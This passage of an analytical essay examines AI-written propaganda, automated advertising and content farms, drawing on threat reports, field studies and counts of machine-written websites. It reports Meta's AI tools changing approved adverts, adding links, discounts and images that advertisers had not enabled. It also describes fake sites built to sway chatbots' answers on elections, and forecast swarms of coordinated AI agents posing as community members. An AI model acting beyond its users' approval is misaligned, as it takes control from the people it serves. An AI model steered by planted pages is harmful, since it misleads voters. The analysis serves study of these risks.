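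Sellek has an interest in making the project sound harmless, but his figures show that such a campaign spends far more on accounts than on text. Suppose an account costs 30 cents, as in the earlier example of a fake network. If only one in ten works, each working account costs $3, enough to pay for more than 30,000 unread posts at the price of GPT-6 Luna. A better way of writing the posts would therefore save the operator hardly anything.

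### Fake accounts on X posted less, not more

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that accounts covertly or automatically sharing pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content on X halved their posts between 2024 and 2026, even though text that nobody checks takes little effort to produce. The company, an American contractor, trained classifiers to identify these accounts and compared data from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no large increase.

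The operators seem to have put their effort into quality instead. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for the pro-Russian accounts and doubled for the pro-Chinese ones. The median number of languages used by pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six, probably through machine translation. Two Six Technologies concludes that these operators have not widely adopted agents to open new accounts, perhaps because they lack the skills or X blocks the attempts.

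Few people reacted to the posts either way. A typical account received one like, reply or share for every three to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post. In 2026, original material made up 72% of the posts from these accounts, compared with 10% across all the fake accounts. Many of the other accounts existed to pass on what these few had written.

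This study is a useful check on the company reports because it does not rely on an AI company's bans, but it also misses some accounts. It excludes accounts created to spread a single story and those that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine. It doesn't cover Iranian or Israeli accounts either, so it doesn't contradict the New York Times. The classifiers found 83% of the relevant accounts on average, but that figure can only refer to accounts the company already knew how to label. If agents passed for ordinary people, the real share found would be lower without anyone noticing.

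Posts that no editor has read could be worth the money even if few people engage with them. If one post in 50 drew a reaction, ten million posts would draw 200,000 reactions and cost about $1,000 to write. This assumes that the reaction rate stays the same as the volume grows, which seems unlikely because the audience doesn't grow with it. Ten million posts spread over 10,000 accounts would also mean 1,000 posts per account, and many of the reactions may come from other fake accounts.

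### Propaganda that other people's editors published

Placing stories in real news outlets has worked better. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that hid behind invented researchers and journalists. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6, and few get beyond 2. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI gave the Iranian operation a 4 and the Russian one a 5, and had not previously reported any campaigns it considers high-impact.

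The Iranian operation is more useful for comparing methods because the same operators tried two. They used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, and to polish long articles and write pitches to editors under seven false names. The comments received few likes, views or replies. But Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million followers on Facebook.

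An article in a large outlet does not necessarily get many readers. Johnson notes that the articles also often drew few comments or reactions. The articles may have reached more people than the fake accounts did, as OpenAI concluded, without persuading many of them.

Outside editors usually had to accept the articles before they ran. The operators therefore had more reason to work on them than on comments, since a fake journalist can lose an outlet by sending a bad pitch, while a bad comment goes unnoticed among the others. Daily Kos, an American site, was an exception: one of the seven fake journalists published there in a section that staff do not review in advance. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who said that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years ago to write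 text that legitimate outlets accepted. Editors who judge strangers partly by the quality of their prose are now easier to fool.

The Russian operation relied mostly on people. It controlled a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark, and recruited employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of the center's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which led to fact-checks and official denials, but these fakes were a small part of what they used ChatGPT for.

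Its high rating came from an episode in Peru, where a single fake that drew on a real grievance spread further than thousands of posts usually do. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

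OpenAI has better evidence about the reach of placed stories than about the value of human review. More human work went into the Iranian articles than into the comments, but the articles also had established outlets to distribute them. Nobody tested how carefully edited comments or unedited articles would have done. The case of the MEK-aligned network, which had a committee behind it, suggests that editing alone doesn't bring an audience.

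People can also produce careless propaganda without a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting it, but, as Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* points out, OpenAI's models did not write the articles on its website. Dozens of these articles were attributed to the wrong people. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author did not know the site was using her name, and that others had died before the institute existed. The institute's operators evidently either tolerated such errors or didn't check for them.

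### Reports to the boss

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in some they took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a campaign about American data centres in which operators of accounts linked to China also used ChatGPT to write and polish reports on their work. OpenAI saw no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

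An operator's employer may never find out how the public reacted. If a department pays its staff by the number of posts, unread posts and posts with mistakes still count. A bad post then harms the operator even less than would be expected from the small audience alone. The operator also has a reason to publish posts that nobody reads and that have no effect, so a large unread campaign is poor evidence that the method works.

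### Distribution, demand and swarms

Nimmo made a more general argument in May 2024, when OpenAI published its first report on influence operations. He told Michigan Public (2024) that all the operations in the report mixed AI-generated and human material, and that AI did not solve their main problem, distribution. An operator could generate content but would struggle without a way to "land it in front of people" that seemed credible. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this argument. In Anthropic's cases, Russian state media, which already had radio and television audiences, had the widest genuine reach.

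Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had gone further in 2023. They argued that even before language models, supply did not limit how much misinformation people saw, because the web already held far more than anyone consumed. Most people see little of it, and the minority who see a lot are often looking for it and can easily find it. If a model wrote another million false articles, they would therefore mostly go unread. The three researchers also doubted that better or more personalised text would change much.

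The two arguments have different implications for an operator who can buy distribution, as some have. Iranian operators ran paid campaigns on more than 100 channels, and Storm-1516, the operation that CopyCop serves, paid influencers. If distribution is the only bottleneck, cheap text becomes valuable once the operator buys an audience. If demand is the bottleneck, even a good channel helps only with stories that people want. Neither argument applies very well to a campaign meant only to bury a subject.

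During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, people wanted news faster than reliable sources supplied it. Brookings, an American research institute, found that AI-generated videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks. X was also paying users according to how often others saw their posts. This supports the view that demand matters, but also shows that demand can rise very suddenly. Whoever can produce something within minutes then has an advantage, which a human check reduces.

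Other Iranian material succeeded without deceiving anyone. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote that Iran's Lego-style videos mocking the Trump administration had been effective in reaching people and that "deception isn't the point", as quoted in the Gateway Journalism Review. Analysts told PBS that the grasp of American culture shown in the videos came from decades of Iranian government propaganda work. A joke about American politics can easily fail to be funny even though it has no facts to get wrong, and these jokes seem to have depended on people who knew their audience.

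Researchers writing in *Science* in 2026 replied to this kind of scepticism by warning of a different sort of campaign, run by swarms of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and coordinate with each other. Such agents could join existing communities, test messages, keep the ones that work and make a rare opinion look common. They would provide the distribution that Nimmo thought AI could not, because people would see the messages in groups they already trusted.

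Laboratory experiments in which models persuaded people in conversation, even with false claims, give some support to one part of this. The rest is mainly a forecast. The campaigns in the New York Times report had the agents and the fake accounts, but officials called them crude, and nobody has shown that they changed what a community believed. Two Six Technologies found no general move to agents on X. But a swarm that worked as the researchers fear would be very hard to find, so it would be missing from the company reports that make most operations look ineffective.

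These reports understate reach in another way. Anthropic says that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so some of the low ratings reflect its own intervention. That explanation is less convincing for the French network, which had published nearly 9,000 articles by then. Renée DiResta, who researches propaganda, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

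### Sites written for chatbots

Some operators may get around the shortage of human readers by writing for chatbots. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, August 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a sham think tank that posed as American. A marketing firm whose client was Israel's government was behind it. The institute published over 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, apparently intended for search engines and AI assistants. Reading every report carefully at that speed would have taken a sizeable staff.

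Two months later, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a network of fake local news sites across 14 American states. Researchers said the sites' articles about political races were meant to make chatbots favour certain candidates.

This changes the argument about demand, because someone who would never visit a fake local newspaper may still ask a chatbot about a county council candidate, and the chatbot may fetch the newspaper's page. Few other pages discuss local races, so an operator writing for chatbots has a good reason to cover every race. Neither case establishes that the sites changed a chatbot's answers or anyone's vote, and it might be that no person or program reads the reports and articles.

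## Automated advertising

Propagandists often have little idea whether their text influenced anyone. Advertisers find out sooner, because a website records each click and a shop records each sale. They can publish many versions of an advert and keep the ones that sell, without anyone judging the wording beforehand.

Software wrote adverts for large companies several years before ChatGPT. In 2018 the marketing arm of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, released a tool that wrote product descriptions from a link to a product page. Alibaba said that the tool could write 20,000 lines a second and had passed the Turing test, meaning that readers could not tell its copy from a person's. Neither claim is evidence that the copy sold more, and merchants still picked a line from the tool's suggestions. JPMorgan Chase published figures on customers' responses. In 2019, after a trial that had begun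 in 2016, the bank signed a five-year contract with Persado, an American company whose software chooses the wording of marketing messages. The bank reported that clicks rose by 450% in the best case. In one test, the bank's own line, "Access cash from the equity in your home", brought in about 25 loan applications a week. Persado's version, which began "It's true" and promised that customers could "unlock" the cash, brought in 47. Both lines make the same factual claim, so the increase came from the wording or the presentation.

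### Meta's plan for 2026

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wanted to let brands create and target adverts entirely with its AI tools by the end of 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports* (2025), a brand could supply a product image and a budget, and Meta's AI would generate the advert. MediaPost's *Meta Plans To Automate All Ad Creation By 2026* adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told an analyst that advertisers might one day need only connect a bank account.

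Meta has since built many of the parts. In June 2026 it announced what PPC Land (2026) called an end-to-end creative tool. In October, Meta said that its business assistant would be able to generate parts of an advert, update its targeting and change its budget (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), advertisers still supplied an objective, a budget, a country and a set of assets, the pictures and text from which Meta's system assembles adverts. In November, Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, was not yet available in the company's tools for altering adverts, according to *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026).

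Over 9 million small businesses use at least one AI creative tool, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). A quarter earlier, PPC Land reported over 8 million advertisers, up from 4 million at the end of 2024. These totals don't show how many adverts a machine wrote, because they may include businesses that only let Meta extend the background of a single photograph.

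Meta also reported that Advantage+, its set of automated campaign tools, was bringing in over $75 billion a year. That is nearly a third of its annualised advertising revenue for the second quarter. But Rijo explains that a campaign counts as Advantage+ when Meta's system controls the budget, the audience and the placement, even if a person wrote every word of the adverts.

There is one outside estimate of how many adverts contain generated material. Rijo (2026) reported in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that Resemble AI scanned Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands and flagged AI-made media in one file in 11. Resemble AI sells software that detects such media, and any false alarms would make its figure too high. The scan can't show whether a person approved the files before they ran.

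### Changes that nobody approved

Some adverts certainly reach the public in a version that no person has seen, though nobody outside Meta knows what share. Meta's developer documentation describes a bundle of "standard enhancements" that makes several variations of an advert and shows each account a personalised one. The advertising trainer Jon Loomer notes in *Which Advantage+ Creative Enhancements Should You Turn On?* that advertisers can preview each possible change. This provides a human check only if somebody looks at the previews, and advertisers don't choose which person sees which version.

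Meta's default settings vary by feature. According to its list of features, Meta automatically fits images to different positions on the page unless the advertiser opts out, but its instructions for generating new text through its programming interface begin with opting in. Meta (2023) told developers of advertising software that if they offered no preview, it would decide which campaigns should use the enhancements and turn them on itself.

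Meta can also change an advert after the advertiser has approved it. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), Susan Harangi, who buys advertising for the agency Edge Marketing, said that Meta had applied enhancements to adverts built before those features existed. Another agency, Exverus, said that Meta's AI had added links, translated text and generated images from brands' photographs, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. Exverus pulled running adverts to remove the changes, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026).

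Meta then proposed terms that would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features created or changed, including features Meta had switched on itself, according to an Adweek article cited in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Earlier wording quoted by Adweek held advertisers responsible only when they had chosen to use the tools. After publishers complained about a different part of the new terms, on website crawling, Meta moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November, according to *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026). It then paused the change altogether, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026).

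The dispute shows a gap in the cost model, which assumes that whoever decides to skip a check also pays for the errors. Meta sets the defaults, but the advertiser pays for most of the mistakes. Rijo notes that the existing terms limit Meta's liability to $100 or a year of the advertiser's fees, whichever is greater. Meta can therefore gain from a change nobody reads, even when the change costs the advertiser more than a review would have. Meta has been more careful with one of its internal agents. After the agent began hallucinating in real use, Meta's engineers split its work among 14 narrower agents controlled by a fixed program, and people still make significant edits to about a third of the system's changes.

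Google has automated its adverts in much the same way. In 2018 it began suggesting new text adverts to some advertisers and running them after 14 days unless they objected. Its newer products, Performance Max and AI Max, can write headlines from the advertiser's website and match them to individual searches. Advertisers can turn off the automated writing or delete a headline they dislike, but some people may already have seen it.

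### How an advert wins

In its simplest form, automated selection has four steps:

1. The system makes several variants, for example by combining different headlines, pictures and descriptions.
2. It shows each variant to a small part of the audience.
3. It counts the clicks or sales that each one produces.
4. It spends more on the variants with the best results, and usually keeps testing a few others in case they improve.

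Meta's system also predicts how each person will respond. For every advertising slot, it multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the person will take the action the advertiser wants, such as buying something, and then adds a score for the advert's quality. The quality score includes complaints from people who hide the advert and penalises sensational language. An exaggerated advert can therefore lose points for annoying people, but no part of the formula measures whether its claims about the product are true.

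Besides this automated check on how people respond, Meta checks adverts against its advertising rules, mostly with software and usually before they appear. This can stop obvious violations, but software cannot determine from a picture of a jacket whether the jacket leaks. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters, from Meta's internal documents, that the company banned advertisers only when its software predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud, and charged other suspected advertisers more for their adverts. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud.

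Selection also makes ads harder to review. When Meta launched its automated shopping campaigns in 2022, it promised they would test up to 150 creative combinations, Rijo writes. Five headlines, five descriptions and six pictures make 150 combinations, which would take two and a half hours to review at a minute each. Reviewing the 16 parts separately would take about a quarter of an hour, but would miss errors that arise only in combination, such as the headline "Half price" above a picture of a jacket that isn't on sale.

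### A jacket that isn't waterproof

Suppose a shop sells a jacket that keeps out light rain but leaks in heavy rain. The shop has two versions of its advert, one with that description and one with the words "fully waterproof". It makes $15 on each jacket before advertising costs, and showing an advert 100,000 times costs $1,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Per 100,000 views | "Keeps off a shower" | "Fully waterproof" |
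|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Sales (one click in ten) | 100 | 150 |
| Income after the cost of the jackets | $1,500 | $2,250 |
| Profit after paying for the adverts | $500 | $1,250 |

If the system first shows each variant 10,000 times, the honest one should get about 100 clicks and the false one about 150. The chance that the honest variant gets more clicks is less than one in a thousand, so the system shifts the budget to the false one almost at once. Sales take longer to show a difference. If the honest variant is expected to make about 10 sales and the false one about 15, the honest one would sell at least as many in nearly one test in five. Refunds come later still, and the system has no record of them unless the shop reports them.

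Now suppose that each refund costs the shop $30, made up of the lost $15 and another $15 for postage and a jacket it can't resell. If 5% of the honest advert's customers want their money back, its profit falls to $350. The false advert earns

$1,250 − $4,500*f*

where *f* is the share of its customers who get a refund. The two are equal when *f* is 20%. Below that, lying pays. If every refund also comes with a complaint that takes $10 of staff time, the false advert stops paying at about 16%.

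A legal penalty can stop it sooner. With 10% refunds and no complaints, the false claim earns an extra $450 per 100,000 views. A $50,000 penalty removes the incentive if the shop has more than a 0.9% chance of receiving it. But if the shop buys ten million views and people respond at the same rate, the extra profit is $45,000, and the chance would have to exceed 90%. A fixed penalty therefore deters a large campaign less than a small one, unless the large one is much more likely to incur it.

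Meta would receive $1,000 per 100,000 views from either advert. With a 10% refund rate, 135 customers would keep a jacket that doesn't do what the advert promised, which is a third-party cost. Unlike El and Zou's simulated customers, these buyers would discover the false claim when it rained.

The shop's owner may not know that the false claim led to the sales. The advertising agency Brainlabs warned that Meta's AI could improve a brand's results while leaving the brand unsure what had worked, as Rijo reported. An owner who sees only rising sales has no particular reason to read the advert that sold the most.

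### What field experiments have measured

In 2025 Meta researchers led by Daniel Jiang used data on clicks to train a model that writes advert text. They first trained another model to predict which texts would attract more clicks, using past campaigns in which advertisers had run several texts for the same advert. They then used its predictions to train the writing model. Over ten weeks they randomly assigned nearly 35,000 advertisers to be offered suggestions from either this model or an older one trained to imitate good adverts. The advertisers produced 640,000 variations, and the new model's group got 6.7% more clicks per view. If the models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

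This was a real and very large experiment, but Meta sells the product, and the experiment compared the model with another model, not with human writers. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use. The result shows that training on clicks produces more clicks, which gives the mechanism some support, but it doesn't show that the advertisers' choice was unnecessary.

In 2025, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral assigned more than 2,000 people to make adverts with either another person or an AI agent. The participants made about 11,000 adverts, and the researchers ran a selection on X, where people saw them about five million times. Teams with an AI wrote better text, while teams of two people produced better images. On X, adverts from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. Every team included at least one person, so the study measured the effect of replacing a colleague with AI, not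 of AI working alone.

Images have produced larger differences. Jochen Hartmann, Yannick Exner and Samuel Domdey tested banner adverts in a field study with more than 173,000 views. Their best AI-generated image got up to 50% more clicks per view than a professional stock photograph. Using only the best result favours the AI, although an automated system would also keep only its best image.

Exner, Hartmann and two other researchers then analysed a much larger set of real adverts from the advertising company Taboola, with over 500 million views. AI-made adverts had a click rate of 0.76%, against 0.65% for the others. When the researchers compared adverts from the same advertiser on the same day, the two kinds did about equally well, so much of the gap probably came from differences between the advertisers who used AI and those who didn't. Adverts that looked artificial did worse than AI-made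 adverts that people thought were made by humans.

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri and colleagues found that adverts generated entirely by AI drew about 19% more clicks than human-made ones in a field test, but that using AI to modify a human-made advert brought no clear improvement. If this holds more widely, Meta risks embarrassing brands for very little gain when it automatically adds an illustration to a finished advert. But Meta's tools change many things besides pictures, and the company can measure their effect on far more adverts than the researchers could.

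Vendors report bigger benefits for the whole system. Rijo cites Meta's finding, from 15 tests, that its automated shopping campaigns cost 12% less per purchase than the advertisers' usual ones. Meta's campaigns also automated the targeting and the budget, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the machine-made variants. Even a test of two adverts can mislead. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz have shown that advertising platforms may deliver each advert to different kinds of people, because their software looks for each advert's most likely customers. One advert may therefore do better because of who saw it.

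These studies show that machine-made adverts can sell about as well as human ones, which makes human writers easier to replace. They don't show the same for human reviewers, because none of them checked whether the adverts' claims were true or compared adverts that a person had approved with similar ones that nobody had read.

### Puffery and factual claims

Much advertising makes no factual claim, so the idea that accuracy matters little in marketing is partly right. Lawyers use the word *puffery* for vague praise or obvious exaggeration that no reasonable customer would rely on, such as "the jacket of your dreams". A model can write such lines without making factual errors. The Kenyan operator who used one template for politicians and shops was mostly requesting puffery.

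An advertising claim such as "fully waterproof" is factual because someone can test it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before publishing them, and it usually expects scientific evidence for claims about health. An advertiser can break this rule without meaning to deceive anyone, so having used a model to write the claim is no defence. Even a true claim can break the rule if the company had no evidence for it at the time, so it is risky to publish a model's factual claims unread, even when they are correct.

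Whether a slogan is puffery or a factual claim depends on context. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a US appeals court held that the slogan was puffery on its own, but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it in adverts comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. A system that combines headlines and descriptions automatically can create the same problem by placing a harmless slogan next to a comparison.

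In the cost model, puffery raises the usable share *p*, because almost any fluent sentence is usable. Factual claims raise the cost of a bad output *D*, though much less for an anonymous web shop than for a national chain.

### Adverts that embarrassed their brands

Brands have complained about automated changes to their adverts even when the changes were not false. The online bookseller Bookshop.org found that Meta had added an illustration to an advert designed by people, after an account update switched the feature on. Rijo reports that the company wrote that Meta had "ruined" the advert without its knowledge, and that it then turned off all the AI features. In 2025 Business Insider described a similar case at True Classic, which sells clothes to young men. Meta's tools had replaced the man in one of the company's most successful adverts with a cheerful, AI-generated grandmother in an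 armchair.

An accurate statement can also cost a company money. In *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, Hutchinson (November 2026) reported that Meta's tools had taken discounts from a shop's website and shown them in its adverts, although the shop had turned promotions off in the advert it copied. The discounts were real, but a shop may intend a $10 discount only for existing customers. If 1,000 new customers claim it, the shop gives away $10,000. The advert would probably still look successful if judged by clicks. The shop could prevent this by changing a second setting elsewhere in its account.

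Some generated marketing misdescribes the product. In February 2024 families paid up to £35 a ticket for Willy's Chocolate Experience in Glasgow, which the organiser had advertised with AI-generated pictures of a lavish wonderland full of sweets, and found a sparsely decorated warehouse. Parents complained, somebody called the police, and the organiser closed the event early and promised refunds. A quick reading would have caught the nonsense words in the pictures, such as "catgacating". The more expensive error was that the pictures sold tickets by showing a beautiful place that didn't exist.

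Human review doesn't always prevent mistakes of this kind. Google made a television advert for the 2025 Super Bowl in which its Gemini model helped a Wisconsin cheese shop describe its products. The advert displayed the false claim that Gouda accounted for 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption, and Google edited it after an online critic pointed out the error. A Google executive said that the figure was not a hallucination because several websites repeated it. Many people must have seen the advert before Google released it, but apparently none of them checked the figure.

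Journalists report the funny or expensive failures, so these cases are a poor guide to how often automated adverts go wrong. They do show that brands with a reputation to protect respond by restoring human control. Harangi told Gray that Meta's tools required additional quality checks, and several agencies had switched the tools off. The millions of small businesses that use them may be less careful or have less time, but nobody has measured how many read their adverts.

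### Where a person still has to approve

In November 2023, Meta said that advertisers could not yet use its generative AI tools for ads about politics, housing, jobs, credit, health, medicines or financial services.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, requires a qualified senior employee to approve most advertising material for ordinary investors before a firm uses it. The firm must supervise its posts in interactive online discussions but need not approve each one first, probably because approval would take too long.

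In the United States, an advert for a loan that mentions certain details, such as the size of a monthly payment, must also state other terms of the loan. If software changes "Borrow against your home" to "Borrow for $99 a month" because more people click on it, the new line could make the advert illegal even if $99 is correct. Software that shortens the text could do the same by cutting the required terms.

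Medicines have some of the strictest rules, although they differ between countries. The US regulator requires adverts for prescription drugs to present a fair balance of benefits and risks. It does not generally approve them in advance, but companies have their own medical and legal staff review the text. The European Union bans advertising prescription medicines to the public. In the United Kingdom, the industry's code requires a doctor or pharmacist to certify the final form of promotional material for health professionals before a company issues it. A model may write the draft, and a pharmacist could in principle certify all 150 combinations of an advert's parts. But if the system then rewrites a sentence for an individual reader, nobody has certified the version that reader sees.

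## Content farms and the CNET corrections

A content farm publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money or search ranking. It sells its readers nothing, unlike a shop, which eventually hears from its customers if it advertises a leaky jacket as waterproof. An advertising network such as Google's AdSense places ads around each article and pays the site's owner for views or clicks, so the owner has usually earned the money before the reader can find out whether the article is true.

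### What a page costs and what it earns

A page that cost *K* dollars to produce and earns *R* dollars per thousand views pays for itself after 1,000 × *K*/*R* views. Both numbers vary widely, and the public figures for *R* come mostly from site owners. The newsletter AI in Disguise assumes $2 per thousand views. Finxter's *How to Make Money with AI Writers (Koala Review)* reports $10 to $40 per thousand visitors. One site owner told readers of Tech2Geek that 1,500 to 3,000 views a day brought in 30 cents, or 10 to 20 cents per thousand.

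The marketing agency Graphite says in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that companies spend "hundreds of dollars" on human writing. *AI in Disguise* budgets $5 for a machine-written article. A journalist at 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for a website that automatically rewrote other outlets' news. The site published 53 articles on one day in June 2024. If it kept up that rate for a month, the purchase price would come to 23 cents per article, excluding running costs.

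| Page | Views needed at $0.20 per thousand | At $2 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, $200 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Machine-written, $5 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Fully automated, $0.23 | 1,150 | 115 | 23 |

AI in Disguise assumes that an article gets 2,000 views a month. At $2 per thousand views, the human-written page would take more than four years to earn back its cost, and the $5 page would take about five weeks. A farm can therefore cover subjects that would never have earned back a writer's fee.

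Paying somebody to check each page for five minutes at Musser's midpoint wage costs 46 cents, which adds 9% to the cost of the $5 page but triples the cost of the automated one. The checker is worth paying only if errors reduce the farm's income, and they may hardly do so. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) compared sites consisting mostly of machine-written text with other sites. Only 3.1% of the machine-written sites had subscription or donation links, against 8.6% of the others, and they were also less likely to use mailing-list software. They seem to earn their income from single visits, so they lose little future income when a visitor is disappointed.

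He and Govindan also looked for sites that shared an advertising or affiliate account. The largest such group they found was 18 sites with one AdSense account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of one fictitious author, and together they had over 290,000 posts. Reading them all, at five minutes each, would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. Another 32 sites carried no adverts. They linked to sites that pay a Russian network for links to boost their search rankings, so the 32 sites could make money without human readers.

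Some owners care about facts. eBiz Facts quotes a blogger who said that one AI-generated travel post had earned $4,840 in 30 days. She bought 27,256 clicks for it at 4 cents each and earned 5.6 cents per click, a gain of about $430. She had pasted in trusted facts and told the model to use nothing else. She didn't reveal the post, so nobody can check the figures, but her method suggests accuracy can be worth some effort when a single page earns thousands of dollars.

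### OpenAI's early rules

OpenAI foresaw this business. The essay *Autoregressive Propaganda* quotes the company's early rules for GPT-3, which barred applications for "scalably generating articles or blog posts for SEO purposes" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making pages rank higher in search results). The rule exempted trusted users who generated articles for themselves. Other rules barred applications that automatically wrote news on sensitive subjects, and those that posted automatically or nearly automatically on social media and in "other moderately high-stakes domains". In effect, OpenAI was asking for human checks in some of the uses where publishers had the least reason to pay for them.

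The rules did not keep away the GPT-3 spammers whom Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned in 2022. The essay had predicted that models would do everything on the barred list within a decade. It also argued that flooding a forum with plausible rubbish would be much easier than flooding it with persuasive messages. GPT-3 wrote the second half of the essay, including links to pages that didn't exist.

### Counting AI-written news sites

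The best-known count of AI content farms comes from NewsGuard, which sells its data to advertisers. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, NewsGuard's analysts made their first count in April 2023 by searching for phrases that chatbots often produce, then using a text classifier to confirm that a model had written most of each site. This method could find only farms that had left such phrases in their articles. NewsGuard (2023) listed 150 sites that June, more than three times as many as a month earlier.

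By March 2026 the list had 3,006 sites, and NewsGuard (2026) said it was growing by 300 to 500 a month. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put it at 3,749 sites in 16 languages on 23 June, an increase of about 220 a month, well below NewsGuard's stated rate. Part of the rise since 2023 may come from better searching, because software from Pangram Labs now finds likely sites for analysts to review. The list includes state-linked imitation news sites as well as commercial farms.

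It is unclear how many of the counted sites lack human checks. Sadeghi and colleagues give four criteria, including strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. NewsGuard's March announcement gives only the other three: substantial AI content, no clear disclosure, and a presentation that makes readers assume people wrote it. A site could meet all three even if an editor read everything it published.

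By July 2026, the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had identified 15,000 AI-written news sites in French alone, compared with about 75 in May 2024, according to Jordaan (2026) in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Fewer than 300 publishers had launched over three quarters of them. Manach doesn't trust AI detectors and looks instead at how many articles an author publishes, whether the author exists, and which sites share an owner or an advertising account. He keeps the full list secret so that owners won't move their sites, which makes his count hard to verify.

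### How much of the web models have written

Researchers have also sampled the web at random. The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), examined 5.1 million pages archived by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies much of the public web. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles from the same archive. He and Govindan classified whole sites, using 15 pages from each.

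| Study | What it counts | Estimate | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with AI-written or AI-edited text | 24%, August 2026 | Corrected in the estimate |
| He and Govindan | Sites that are mostly machine-written | 20.9%, January to July 2026 | 0.12% false alarms; misses many sites by newer models |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI-written | 50%, first quarter of 2026 | 1.4% to 1.8% false alarms; 0.1% to 2% missed |

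Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published model-written text, to estimate how often their detectors raise false alarms. They used texts of known origin to estimate what share of machine-written text the detectors miss. The figure from He and Govindan is a lower bound because their detector worked well on older models but missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol and all 67 they made with the September 2026 version of a commercial website builder.

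Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had stayed near 50% for five quarters, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages was rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. A steady flow of AI-written articles would still raise AI's share of all pages, because most older pages are human-written. That doesn't explain the acceleration, but Visokay and colleagues also counted shop pages, company pages and text that a model had only edited.

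AI-written text was most common on sites whose publishers probably have the least reputation to lose. Visokay and colleagues estimated that it appeared on 27.5% of pages on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, and on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as those of Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The share was 29.5% for addresses ending in .com and about 6% for American government and university addresses. The researchers He and Govindan found a clear financial motive on 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample and on 60% of the others.

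This pattern only weakly supports the claim that error-tolerant uses lose their human checks first, because someone may have carefully read a machine-written page. Many of the sites that He and Govindan found belong to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses, whose owners may well read what they publish. One car-maintenance site gives better evidence. After ChatGPT's release, each of the site's guides began with a scrap of the formatting code that chatbots put around web pages, which anyone who opened a guide would have seen.

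### What search engines show people

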